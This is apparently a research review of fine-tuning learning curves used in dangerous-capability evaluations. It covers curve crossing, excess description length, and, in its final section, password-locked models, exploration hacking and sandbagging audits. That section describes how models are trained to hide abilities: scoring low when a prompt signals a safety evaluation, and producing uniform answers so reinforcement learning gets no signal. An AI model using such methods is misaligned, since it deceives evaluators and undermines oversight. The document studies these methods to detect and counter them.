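Crossing matters because people often choose between learners after a small trial. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested the effect of crossing with a database of learning curves for 28 learners on 265 datasets. They picked one group of five learners whose curves often cross and another group whose curves rarely do. They ran successive halving, which trains every candidate on a little data, drops the worst performers and repeats with more data for the rest.

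The procedure almost always chose the best or second-best learner in the group whose curves rarely crossed, and did so less often in the other group. Yan and colleagues also measured regret, the final error of the chosen learner minus that of the best one, and found a similar pattern. An evaluator who screens twenty language models with 50 examples each and studies only the leaders in depth is using the same kind of procedure, and runs the same risk of dropping the model that would eventually do best.

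The database also shows that two curves can cross more than once. About 14 percent of its curves were significantly "ill-behaved", meaning that the error rose with more data or that the gains did not steadily shrink. A curve that dips and recovers can cross another twice. These results come from tabular data and mostly from classical learners with default settings, so the percentages don't apply to language models.

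### What is known about language models

Language models can respond very differently to the same small fine-tuning budget. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on as few as 29 reasoning traces (worked solutions) from another model, DeepSeek R1, recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved.

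This is evidence that the curves have different shapes, but not that they cross. If the largest model was also ahead before training, as one would expect, the traces only widened its lead. The smaller models might catch up with more data, but a result at 29 traces can't show whether they would. The improvement in validation loss also calls for caution, because a model's curve can rise when measured by loss and fall when measured by task performance.

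In another experiment, more data did reverse an initial drop in two small models' scores. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025), He, Shafique and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 reasoning traces for programming problems. With 1,000 traces, both models' scores on a test of competitive programming fell to less than half the original. With 10,000, the scores were about 50 percent above the original, and with 30,000 they were higher still. Qwen's score was 0.126 before fine-tuning and 0.264 with 30,000 traces.

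A model in this valley can look weaker than another model that it would outperform with ten times the data. At 1,000 traces, only 18 percent of Qwen's answers finished within the length limit, so the score partly reflects a style of answering that the model had only half learned. The training procedure may also deepen the valley, because He and colleagues always made five passes through the data in batches of 128, which gives only about 39 steps for 1,000 traces and nearly 1,200 for 30,000. The "best so far" rule would remove the drop from the graph.

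The best evidence on curves that cross is the set of losses that Lin and colleagues published for their 30 models. They averaged the loss over tokens, the pieces a model divides text into, so the losses are comparable only between models that divide text the same way. GPT-2 and LaMini-GPT, a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, do. The table shows their losses on English-to-Chinese translation, where lower is better.

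| Fine-tuning examples | 0 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 12,800 | 1,638,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.403 | 3.079 | 3.037 | 2.955 | 2.276 | 0.929 |
| LaMini-GPT, 124 million parameters | 3.253 | 3.061 | 3.014 | 2.976 | 2.473 | 0.958 |

The instruction-tuned model starts ahead, and the base model overtakes it between 400 and 800 examples. The gaps around the crossing are only about 0.02, which could be chance, since the loss of a larger GPT-2 model on the same task rose by 0.024 when its data doubled from 400 to 800 examples. The crossing itself is less likely to be chance, because the instruction-tuned model leads by 0.15 before training and trails by 0.20 at 12,800 examples.

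But instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. At 774 million parameters, the instruction-tuned version had the lower translation loss at every budget. At about 1.5 billion, the version with the lower loss changed four times, sometimes by a tiny margin.

OPT, a family of models from Meta, gives a more dramatic example on the same translation task:

| Fine-tuning examples | 200 | 12,800 | 102,400 | 1,638,400 |
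|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 3.117 | 2.157 | 1.426 | 0.881 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 2.761 | 1.963 | 1.433 | 0.883 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 2.480 | 1.987 | 1.530 | 1.081 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 1.987 | 1.917 | 1.831 | 1.738 |

On translation, the final order of the four models is the reverse of their order at 200 examples, so all six pairs of curves cross. Four pairs cross on a mixture of instruction tasks and none on summarisation. Across the three tasks, the curves cross in 10 of the 18 comparisons, and in each of those the larger model leads at 200 examples and the smaller one leads at the end.

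This result is suspicious because a larger model of the same design, trained on the same data, should be able to do at least as well as a smaller one. Lin and colleagues searched for good settings, but the lowest learning rate they tried for models above 700 million parameters was 0.00003. Je and Raffel used a third of that for a model with 8 billion parameters. The rates Lin and colleagues tried may have been too high for the largest OPT model, in which case the training procedure caused some of the crossings.

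There is little direct evidence of crossing in language models. In the clearest published cases, small models released between 2019 and 2023 were compared on loss instead of success at a task. These cases show that curves can cross, but not how often they do among current models or on dangerous tasks.

There is somewhat better evidence that early rankings mislead. Lin and colleagues chose models by their results on a small subset of the data. On the instruction data, the correlation between these results and performance on the full dataset was 0.16 with 1/512 of the data and 0.61 with 1/8. Zero-shot performance had a correlation of −0.11 on the instruction data and −0.49 on summarisation. These figures combine models that split text into tokens differently, so they are only a rough guide.

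### Ranking the models anyway

Someone deciding which of two models to restrict or test further may need to rank them even though their curves cross. Several rules could produce a ranking, but they don't all rank A and B the same way.

| Rule | Range or budgets considered | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Rank only by dominance | 0 to 10,000 examples | Neither |
| Compare at the actor's budget | 100 examples | A, by 0.55 to 0.30 |
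| Compare at the actor's budget | 10,000 examples | B, by 0.90 to 0.62 |
| Average over likely budgets | 100 and 10,000, equally likely | B, by 0.60 to 0.585 |
| Average over likely budgets | 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, equally likely | A, by 0.54 to 0.51 |
| Worst case, by highest score | Up to 10,000 examples | B, by 0.90 to 0.62 |
| Worst case, by largest shortfall | Up to 10,000 examples | A, which trails by at most 0.28 against B's 0.32 |

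**Ranking only by dominance** produces a partial order, in which some pairs of models are ranked and others aren't. The curves support every ranking it gives, but it gives none in the cases where people disagree. On the translation task, it would leave all four OPT models unranked. It is also sensitive to small differences. A model that trails its rival by 0.01 before fine-tuning doesn't dominate it, even if it is far ahead at every other budget.

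It is better to state the budget ranges in which each model leads, as in the statement about A and B above, than to ignore gaps below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, X can count as equal to Y, and Y as equal to Z, while X counts as better than Z.

**Comparing at the budget of the relevant actor** answers a practical question, such as what a hobbyist with 100 examples could achieve. But the evaluator has to guess the budget, and an estimate of "about 400 examples, give or take a factor of three" covers the whole range in which the order of A and B is uncertain. The guess can also go out of date. If someone publishes a dataset for the task, a hobbyist's budget could rise from 100 to 10,000 examples, and the ranking would reverse even though neither model had changed.

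Some actors don't have a fixed budget and will keep buying examples for as long as they are worth the money. Mohr and van Rijn describe utility curves for this situation, which combine performance with the cost of data and training. Suppose a perfect score is worth 1,000 dollars, a partial score is worth its share of that, and each example costs c dollars. The value of a model trained on b examples is then

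U(b) = 1,000 × f(b) − c × b

At 1 dollar per example, the best measured choice is A with 100 examples, worth 450 dollars. At 10 cents, it is B with 1,000 examples, worth 650 dollars. The best choice switches from B to A when the price rises above about 22 cents. An evaluator may find it easier to estimate the price of an example than the size of someone's budget. But the formula assumes that half the score is worth half the money, which is a poor assumption for tasks like building a weapon, where partial success may be worth nothing.

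**Averaging over a stated distribution of budgets** is useful when there are many possible actors. The normalised area is a special case, and its ranking of the models reversed between the linear and logarithmic axes because the assumed distribution changed. Viering and Loog call it a "curious assumption" that all training sizes are equally likely. Stating the probabilities openly is better, but nobody has good data for them, and small changes to them can change which model ranks higher. If the only possible budgets are 100 and 10,000 examples, B has the higher average once the probability of the larger budget exceeds 47 percent.

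An average score can also hide which model is more dangerous. If the two budgets are equally likely, B's average is slightly higher. But if harm requires a score of 0.50, A is more dangerous, because it reaches that score at both budgets and B does so at only one. If harm requires 0.70, B is more dangerous. An evaluator can avoid this problem by averaging the chance of reaching a harmful score instead of the score itself, but then has to choose which score counts as harmful.

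**Taking the worst case** means comparing the models' highest scores. This needs no probabilities and suits a decision that can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights. But if a curve doesn't fall, its highest score is the one at the largest budget considered. The ranking then depends on where the evaluator sets that limit and ignores the rest of the curve, including A's early lead. If the limit is high, the score may also reflect how well a model learns more than any ability it already had.

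The other version of the worst case uses the largest shortfall, the furthest a model trails its rival at any budget. It takes the whole range of budgets into account, but here it ranks A higher because of a difference of 0.04, which is less than one standard error of the gap between two scores.

When assessing misuse risk, the evaluator often doesn't need to rank the models. If both are available, a person will choose whichever works better with the examples they have, so the relevant score at each budget is the higher of the two. For A and B, those scores are 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90 at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Restricting only one model would leave someone's best option available, either A for the hobbyist or B for the well-funded group.

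## Does a curve show whether training revealed an ability or taught it?

Fine-tuning on ten examples raises Model A's score from 0.10 to 0.40, while Model B needs more than a hundred examples to reach 0.40. A natural explanation is that A already had much of the ability and B lacked it. In that case, fine-tuning would have elicited the ability in A and taught it to B.

The difference matters for risk because people with few resources can bring out a latent ability. A better prompt or many repeated attempts might do so without any training, in which case restricting access to training data would give little protection. Donoway and colleagues argue that the barrier to obtaining an ability is higher and easier to predict when the model has to be taught it.

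When a model needs only a small number of examples to perform a task well, researchers often infer that it already had the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 samples was enough to match the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview, and proposes that the ability was already in the pretrained weights. But the number of samples is a poor measure of how much information the training supplied. The answer to a four-option question gives 2 bits of information to a model that is guessing, whereas a long written-out solution can give thousands.

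### Counting the information in bits

Excess description length (EDL) is an attempt to measure this information directly:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L*, for i from 1 to n

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L* is the final model's loss on the held-out test. The sum is the prequential code length described earlier, and subtracting n × L* leaves the useful information the model has taken from its training data. Later passes through the examples can lower L* but add nothing to the sum.

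Take two invented runs in which the loss starts at 2.0 bits and the final test loss is 0.25. The first run uses four examples, with losses of 2.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3:

EDL = 3.2 − 4 × 0.25 = 2.2 bits.

The second uses 1,000 examples, and the loss falls evenly from 2.0 to 0.25, so it averages 1.125:

EDL = 1,125 − 1,000 × 0.25 = 875 bits.

The models improve by the same amount, but the second absorbs about 400 times as much information.

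Dividing by the number of examples gives 0.55 bits per example for the first run and about 0.88 for the second. The runs differ more clearly when the number of examples varies. The table assumes a single pass, a test loss equal to the loss on the next training example, and no further improvement once the loss reaches 0.25.

| Training examples | 1 | 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
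| First run, EDL per example | 1.40 | 0.55 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Second run, EDL per example | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.88 | 0.088 |

Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing elicitation from teaching by how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. Under elicitation, it falls steadily. Under teaching, it may rise first, because each new example helps the model learn more from the others, and it falls only once the model has learned most of the task.

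A small total EDL is hard to interpret unless we also know how much performance improved. After four examples, the second run has an EDL of only about 0.02 bits because the model has hardly learned anything. EDL is also close to zero when training fails completely or when the model had already mastered the task before training.

### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues work through several toy models, imaginary learners simple enough to analyse by hand. In the simplest, the labels are random. With four equally likely labels, each answer takes 2 bits to encode both before and after training, so 1,000 examples have a code length of 2,000 bits and an EDL of zero. The model may memorise all 1,000 answers, but that doesn't help it predict new ones.

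As a check, evaluators can shuffle the labels and repeat the training. A clearly positive EDL then suggests that something other than the task itself is contributing. This could be the answer format, which shuffling leaves intact. If the evaluator scores the whole output, the remaining EDL roughly indicates how much the format contributed.

Another toy model shows how one example can be enough. A language model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "A simple addition problem", and a single example may settle which kind of answer the trainer wants. In the toy model, the learner starts with m equally likely rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. This removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 3 bits if there are eight rules.

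A yes-or-no label can provide at most 1 bit on average. Donoway and colleagues conclude that one can provide far more, but that is true only of a surprising label. Suppose one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no". A "yes" removes all 3 bits of uncertainty but occurs only one time in eight, and a "no" removes about 0.2 bits, so the average is about 0.54 bits. The explanation works better for the longer answers that language models usually train on, where one example can supply many bits.

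In a third case, a rule applies to only some of the questions. If it saves 1 bit on 5 percent of them, it lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. EDL can therefore be low even when the model improves a lot on a rare type of question. If those questions are the dangerous ones, they need their own test set.

The toy model behind the teaching signature is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set of coupons. Here the coupons are K separate concepts. The learner knows a concept once it has seen an example of it, and this lowers the loss on that concept by Δ bits. With u = n/K, the expected EDL per example is

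EDL/n = Δ × (1 − (1 + u) × e^(−u)) / u

For 100 concepts and a saving of 2 bits each, the formula gives:

| Training examples | 10 | 50 | 100 | 179 | 460 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of concepts seen | 10% | 39% | 63% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| EDL per example, in bits | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The first few examples add little because nearly every test question is still about an unfamiliar concept. With 100 concepts, EDL per example peaks at about 179 examples. Donoway and colleagues describe this as near complete coverage, but the learner has seen only 83 percent of the concepts by then, and seeing all 100 would take about 519 examples on average. A model may therefore still have important things to learn after the peak.

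### Format can imitate elicitation

The last toy model combines a format and a skill. Suppose the format accounts for 1 bit of loss and takes 5 examples to learn, the skill accounts for 2 bits and takes 1,000, and both losses fall at a constant rate. EDL per example is then about 0.5 bits at 5 examples, 0.1 at 50 and 1.0 at 1,000. Someone who measured only up to 50 examples would see EDL per example fall steadily and report elicitation, although the learner had acquired only 5 percent of the skill.

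Benchmark scores can easily mix up format and ability. In *How code helps different tasks?* (2026), the Qwen2.5 model, before fine-tuning, worked out the correct answer to a GSM8K problem, but the scoring program had trouble extracting it because the model ended with an unfinished summary that contained other numbers. Training the model to stop cleanly would have raised its score without improving its arithmetic.

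The opposite mistake is also possible. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) describes models that learned to arrange every answer under the headings Solution, Method and Teaching Points. Their answers became more like the course's reference answers, but a derivation that looked complete could still contain an algebra error. An EDL calculated over the whole text would count the new layout as information absorbed.

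Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. An evaluator can also teach the format first, through instructions or solved examples in the prompt, and start counting the fine-tuning budget from there. Both methods work well for short answers but help less when the ability lies in the written-out reasoning, where it is hard to tell which words are format.

### Do trained models show the same signatures?

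*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, applies EDL to real language models on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Its main finding is that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information when training elicits an ability than when it teaches one.

Donoway and colleagues preview these experiments in their theoretical paper. The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily in the cases they classed as elicitation and rose at first in those they classed as teaching. With shuffled labels, EDL dropped to near zero, as the toy model predicts.

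In the most convincing experiment, researchers first trained the model on a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured EDL on the target task. With this earlier training, the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between easy and hard tasks, because the target task stays the same and only the model's earlier training changes.

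An earlier study with small, controlled tasks fits this result. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) varied how relevant a model's original training was to a later counting task. Models that already had a strongly relevant ability did well on the counting task even at a small learning rate.

Both studies show that prior ability makes learning quick, but an evaluator needs to infer prior ability from quick learning. That inference is safe only if little else makes learning quick, and a very simple task can do so too. A model will learn to answer "banana" to every question after a few examples, but it would be odd to say that the training had revealed a hidden skill. An evaluator can detect cases like this with a control curve, such as the baseline on the "always or never" task in *oLMpics*.

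### Limiting the parameters instead of the examples

A second way to restrict the information is to limit how many parameters training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures how much this recovers of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training the 10 to 100 random parameters mentioned earlier recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent.

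An S-shaped logistic curve fits this relationship. For example, if a logistic curve on a logarithmic axis passes through 50 percent at 100 parameters and 95 percent at 10,000, it gives about 19 percent at 10 parameters and 81 percent at 1,000. The researchers found the same pattern across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

A hundred parameters can't hold much new information. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they hold at most 3,200 bits, and their practical capacity is probably much lower. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would make 360 bits for 100 parameters. That estimate is for whole models, so it is only a rough guide to 100 parameters trained on their own. Still, an elaborate new skill seems unlikely to fit in a few hundred bits, so most of the skill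 was presumably already in the model.

But finding good values for even 100 parameters might take thousands of examples, in which case a hobbyist with ten couldn't elicit the ability. The percentage of the gap recovered can also mislead. Full fine-tuning counts as 100 percent whether it improved the model a lot or hardly at all, so recovering half of a small gap is weak evidence about the ability.

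The number of trained parameters needed also depends on factors other than what the model already knew. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) limited training to a small number of randomly chosen directions, each of which changes many weights together. An image classifier needed more directions to learn CIFAR-100, with 100 categories, than CIFAR-10, with ten. A very small pretrained language model began to train successfully quite abruptly at a certain number of directions, but the paper warns against applying this result to large models. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), full fine-tuning did better relative to training a random subset of parameters when there was more data, so reports of trained-parameter curves should include the dataset size.

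Donoway and colleagues connect the two approaches by dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters. Small adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training elicits an ability, and above about 1 bit per parameter when it teaches one. By these figures, the first invented run would need 22 to 220 trained parameters to match full fine-tuning, and the second would need up to about 875.

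Part of the hundredfold difference between the thresholds may arise only because one kind of run absorbs more bits, and that part isn't separate evidence for two kinds of learning. If both invented runs needed an adapter of at least 1,000 parameters, the thresholds would be 0.002 and 0.9 bits per parameter, just because the second run absorbs more bits. Donoway and colleagues leave open the theoretical basis for the thresholds.

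### How the training procedure changes the answer

EDL depends on both the model and the training procedure, and batch size alone can change it substantially. If the first invented run put its four examples into one batch, the untrained model would predict all of them, at a loss of 2.0 bits each. With the same final test loss, the EDL would be 8 − 1 = 7 bits instead of 2.2.

The learning rate can matter even more. Suppose a model has a latent ability, but the rate is so low that its loss stays near 2.0 throughout the first pass over 1,000 examples. If later passes bring the test loss down to 0.25, the EDL is about 1,750 bits, twice that of the run meant to represent teaching. If training on fewer examples also ended at a test loss of 0.25, EDL per example would stay at about 1.75 bits and match neither signature. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because some procedures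 extract information more efficiently than others. They advise using the same procedure throughout a comparison.

When the fine-tuning budget is very small, a single run may fail to reveal an ability that a model is deliberately hiding. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a method that changes far fewer parameters. With four examples, full fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to an average of 64 percent on MMLU over five trials, with a spread of 19 points. The other method reached 70 percent with a spread of about 1 point. The model had the ability in every trial, but an evaluator who tried full fine-tuning once and got a low score might have concluded that the model needed teaching.

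Ye and Benton likewise reduced the number of expert judgements needed tenfold by using a better procedure, with no change in the model's initial knowledge.

The proof that EDL is never negative on average assumes that each training step, on average, leaves the expected loss on new examples no higher than before. Small learning rates and early stopping help ensure this, but a high learning rate or overfitting can break the assumption. If the loss is 1.0 bit per example throughout the first pass over 1,000 examples and overfitting then raises the test loss to 1.2, the EDL is −200 bits. A negative EDL can't be the amount of information the model absorbed, but it is a useful warning that training has gone wrong.

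Training can also help with some examples and hurt with others. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual examples in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning lowered the loss even on contested examples, where human annotators disagreed about the label, but LoRA raised it on those examples. The average loss may still have fallen, so this doesn't refute the assumption, but it shows that one EDL figure can combine learning on some questions with damage on others.

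Measurement error in the EDL grows with the dataset, because the formula multiplies the test loss by n, the number of examples. An error of 0.02 bits in the test loss changes the EDL by 0.08 bits with four examples and by 200 bits with 10,000. The first invented run has a true total of 2.2 bits, which this error would exceed with more than 110 examples. A very small EDL is therefore easiest to measure at small budgets, although the choice of examples adds the most noise there.

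### Why the shape of the curve doesn't settle it

The proposed signatures also depend on the smallest budget tested. In a single pass, EDL per example is the average loss so far minus the current loss. It falls from the first example to the second only if the second example lowers the loss by less than half as much as the first did. The first invented run meets this condition, since its loss falls by 1.4 bits and then by 0.3, but a model that learns steadily over 20 examples doesn't.

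But most evaluators start at 10 or 50 examples and miss that early rise. In the coupon-collector model, EDL per example peaks at about 36 examples for a task with 20 concepts. An evaluator who started at 50 would see it fall from the first point, which is the elicitation signature, even though the learner began without knowing any of the concepts. The signature can show that learning happened below a certain budget, but not why it was so quick.

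Prior knowledge might even produce the teaching signature. Lin and colleagues' formula for fine-tuning loss has a flat early stretch that gets longer as the model's prior knowledge of the task increases. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate that formula, and assuming a single pass, EDL per example would be:

| Fine-tuning examples | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
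| EDL per example | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The rise lasts until at least 2,000 examples, and a model with more prior knowledge would show a longer rise. Lin and colleagues inferred this effect from the fit of their formula and did not vary prior knowledge directly, so the pre-teaching experiments are stronger evidence. But the two interpretations conflict, and an evaluator shouldn't treat a rising EDL as proof that an ability was absent.

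Some researchers look for evidence outside the training curve. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) tests a method called Unlock, which transfers an ability from one model to another by aligning their internal representations. It worked best when the receiving model already seemed to have the ability, and the researchers infer that Unlock can't add an ability the model lacks. If that is right, a successful transfer would suggest that the receiving model already had the ability. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the alignment might have been poor.

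### Between revealing and teaching

The question may also have no yes-or-no answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models to multiply numbers and included the intermediate steps in only some of the training examples. The models learned to give either a short guess, which was almost always wrong, or a long calculation, which was right. Accuracy was close to zero under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the likeliest next symbol, until reinforcement learning raised it to 100 percent.

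The model could already multiply whenever it wrote out the steps, although training appears to have taught it to multiply if we judge by greedy accuracy. If it wrote out the steps one time in ten, someone who asked 20 times would have about an 88 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer. Selecting the long calculation would then take about 3.3 bits, because its probability is one in ten. A correct guess at the product of two five-digit numbers has a probability of about one in 10 billion, which corresponds to about 33 bits. There are models at every point between these two cases, and no particular number of bits separates elicitation from teaching.

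Fine-tuning can also teach a model something and reveal an ability it already had at the same time. For example, a model that can multiply when the operation is written with one symbol may have to learn that a new symbol means the same thing. The training teaches it the new symbol and reveals that it could already multiply.

*Continually self-improving AI* claims that no amount of later training can elicit an ability the model didn't acquire in its original training. This is true by definition, because eliciting an ability means drawing out one the model already has. The claim doesn't rule out teaching the ability through later training, so an evaluator can't use it to determine how high a fine-tuned model could score.

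For some decisions, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether training revealed an ability or taught it. If someone with 100 examples can get a dangerous score from Model A, the immediate risk is the same either way. The distinction matters more for ways of getting at the ability that the curve doesn't measure, such as prompting and repeated attempts. An evaluator can test these on the model before any fine-tuning by sampling many answers to each question and counting the correct ones. If the model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, and guessing can't explain it, some of the ability was there before training, whatever the EDL is.

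## What have the curves shown for hidden or removed abilities?

When a curve levels off, evaluators usually can't check whether it has reached the model's limit. Researchers have avoided this problem by building models whose abilities they already know. Some train a capable model to hide an ability, while others remove knowledge from a finished model or keep it out of the original training. They can then fine-tune the model and compare the curve with its known abilities.

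### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and Roger built password-locked models, which do a task well only when the prompt contains a particular password. They gathered good and poor answers to the same sort of question, with the poor ones written by a much weaker model. They then trained a strong model to give good answers when the password was present and poor ones when it was missing. The model looks weak to anyone without the password. Its score with the password shows the level that the elicitation curve should reach.

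The next step was to fine-tune the locked models, which had about 7 billion parameters, on correct demonstrations and then test them, leaving out the password both times. On programming and mathematics problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. By comparison, locking the programming model had taken about 1,500 problems.

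Eliciting performance on the MMLU exam took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and Roger suggest that a full written answer carries more information than a single-letter answer like those on MMLU, and is harder to memorise.

On a fourth task, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, the curve rose quickly and then levelled off well below the score with the password. The model had the ability, so the problem must have been the demonstrations. When the researchers replaced them with explanations from the strong model, the curve came very close to the score with the password.

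Demonstrations from Llama 7B, which often gets these tasks wrong, caused the same problem. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they received. An evaluator who didn't know about the password would have mistaken that plateau for the models' limit. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens an evaluation Anthropic published in 2024, in which it fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

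As a check, they also trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers. This shouldn't have helped, but it slightly raised the scores on two of the four tasks. A small rise at the start of a curve is therefore poor evidence that the demonstrations taught or revealed anything.

Training a model to unlock one area usually unlocked others. Demonstrations from one branch or difficulty level of mathematics worked as well as those from the whole range. A model locked on both programming and mathematics usually recovered both after training on only one. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. Much of the transfer remained even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

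However, demonstrations from a task that had never been locked did little to recover the hidden ability. An evaluator without expert demonstrations of a dangerous task might train on a harmless one instead, and the curve could then stay flat even though the model has the dangerous ability.

Hofstätter and colleagues used a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material, to train models whose hidden abilities were harder to bring out. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still brought out the hidden ability in both these models and ordinary locked ones, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the new models' ability, so an evaluator who relied on prompting and steering would have wrongly concluded that they couldn't program. Combining techniques seemed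 to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

### When reinforcement learning finds nothing

For some tasks, nobody can write good demonstrations, but someone can check whether an answer is right. An evaluator can then use reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. This only works if the model already produces some good answers.

Greenblatt and Roger tried several versions of reinforcement learning on their locked models. In one, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and training used the best 64 from each round. This required grading 32,000 solutions, whereas training on one demonstration had often been enough. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that produced hardly any correct solutions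 to reward. Adding some training on mediocre demonstrations often led to high scores in fewer steps.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that resist reinforcement learning on purpose. The reinforcement learning method they used, a common one, compares several answers to the same question. If all the answers earn the same score, the model learns nothing from the rewards. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B to underperform consistently, so good answers almost never appeared.

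Some of these models underperformed only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation, so their scores on ordinary prompts showed what they could do. On a programming test, the locked model passed about 20 percent of the checks when the sign was present and about 65 percent when it wasn't. The table compares the results of the researchers' attempts to recover the ability. "Supervised fine-tuning" means training on correct demonstrations.

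| Model and task | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, weak lock | Score rises to two or three times its starting level | Recovers in about 80 steps |
| Programming, strong lock | Training curve stays flat | Recovers in about 100 steps |
| Biology questions with a search tool | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises from 80 to 98 percent in 10 steps |

By the earlier definition, the strongly locked programming model had saturated under reinforcement learning at its first measured budget. The supervised curve shows that this limit came from the training method. However, the step counts in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because a supervised step shows the model correct answers, while a reinforcement step only grades the answers it already gives.

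The controls make it unlikely that the reinforcement learning was badly set up. An unlocked Qwen3-14B improved on the biology questions under the same training. On a task that required writing fast GPU code, a model that was only prompted to underperform recovered within 100 steps, while a model trained to underperform stayed well below the recovered model's level for more than 500 steps.

The results also depended on small differences in how the ability was hidden. On biology questions without the search tool, fine-tuning overcame one kind of underperformance, raising accuracy from 25 percent, which is chance, to over 50 percent. With another kind, accuracy stayed flat, so an evaluator who saw only that curve would have had no reason to suspect a hidden ability.

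The supervised results are less reassuring than they look, because Jang and colleagues had full correct demonstrations, which an evaluator of a dangerous ability may not have. For the programming task, the researchers took demonstrations from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, and kept only the high-scoring ones. That selection may be why these demonstrations worked so much better than the unreliable ones from Llama 7B. Evaluators could also practically use a weaker model's occasional successes as demonstrations, if someone can recognise them.

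### An audit with hidden answers

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could find out for themselves which models were sandbagging, meaning concealing an ability during an evaluation. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a second team had to say which of them were sandbagging and on which tests.

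To keep the game fair, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from.

The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, without training the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.1. This time they classified two correctly, including a sandbagging model they had missed before.

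Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so a steep rise didn't show that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity is a serious problem when deciding whether to trust a model, though it hardly affects measurements of what the model can do.

The results again depended on the choice of demonstrations. Training on tests where the models weren't sandbagging didn't restore performance on the tests where they were, which agrees with what Greenblatt and Roger found for tasks that had never been locked. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't work either. The study covered only ten models across a trial game and the final one, too few to estimate how often any of these methods would succeed.

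### Are locked models too easy to unlock?

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to, and Greenblatt and Roger give several reasons to think so. A password lock may rest on one simple rule, whereas a natural failure could depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also just trained the strong model to do the task well, so good performance may be easier to bring out than in an ordinary model. Finally, fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be easy to remove.

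Greenblatt and Roger tested the last point with small models of 18 million parameters, which learned to apply a series of simple operations to four digits. Some models learned the whole task before they were locked, while others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, though still only a small number of demonstrations.

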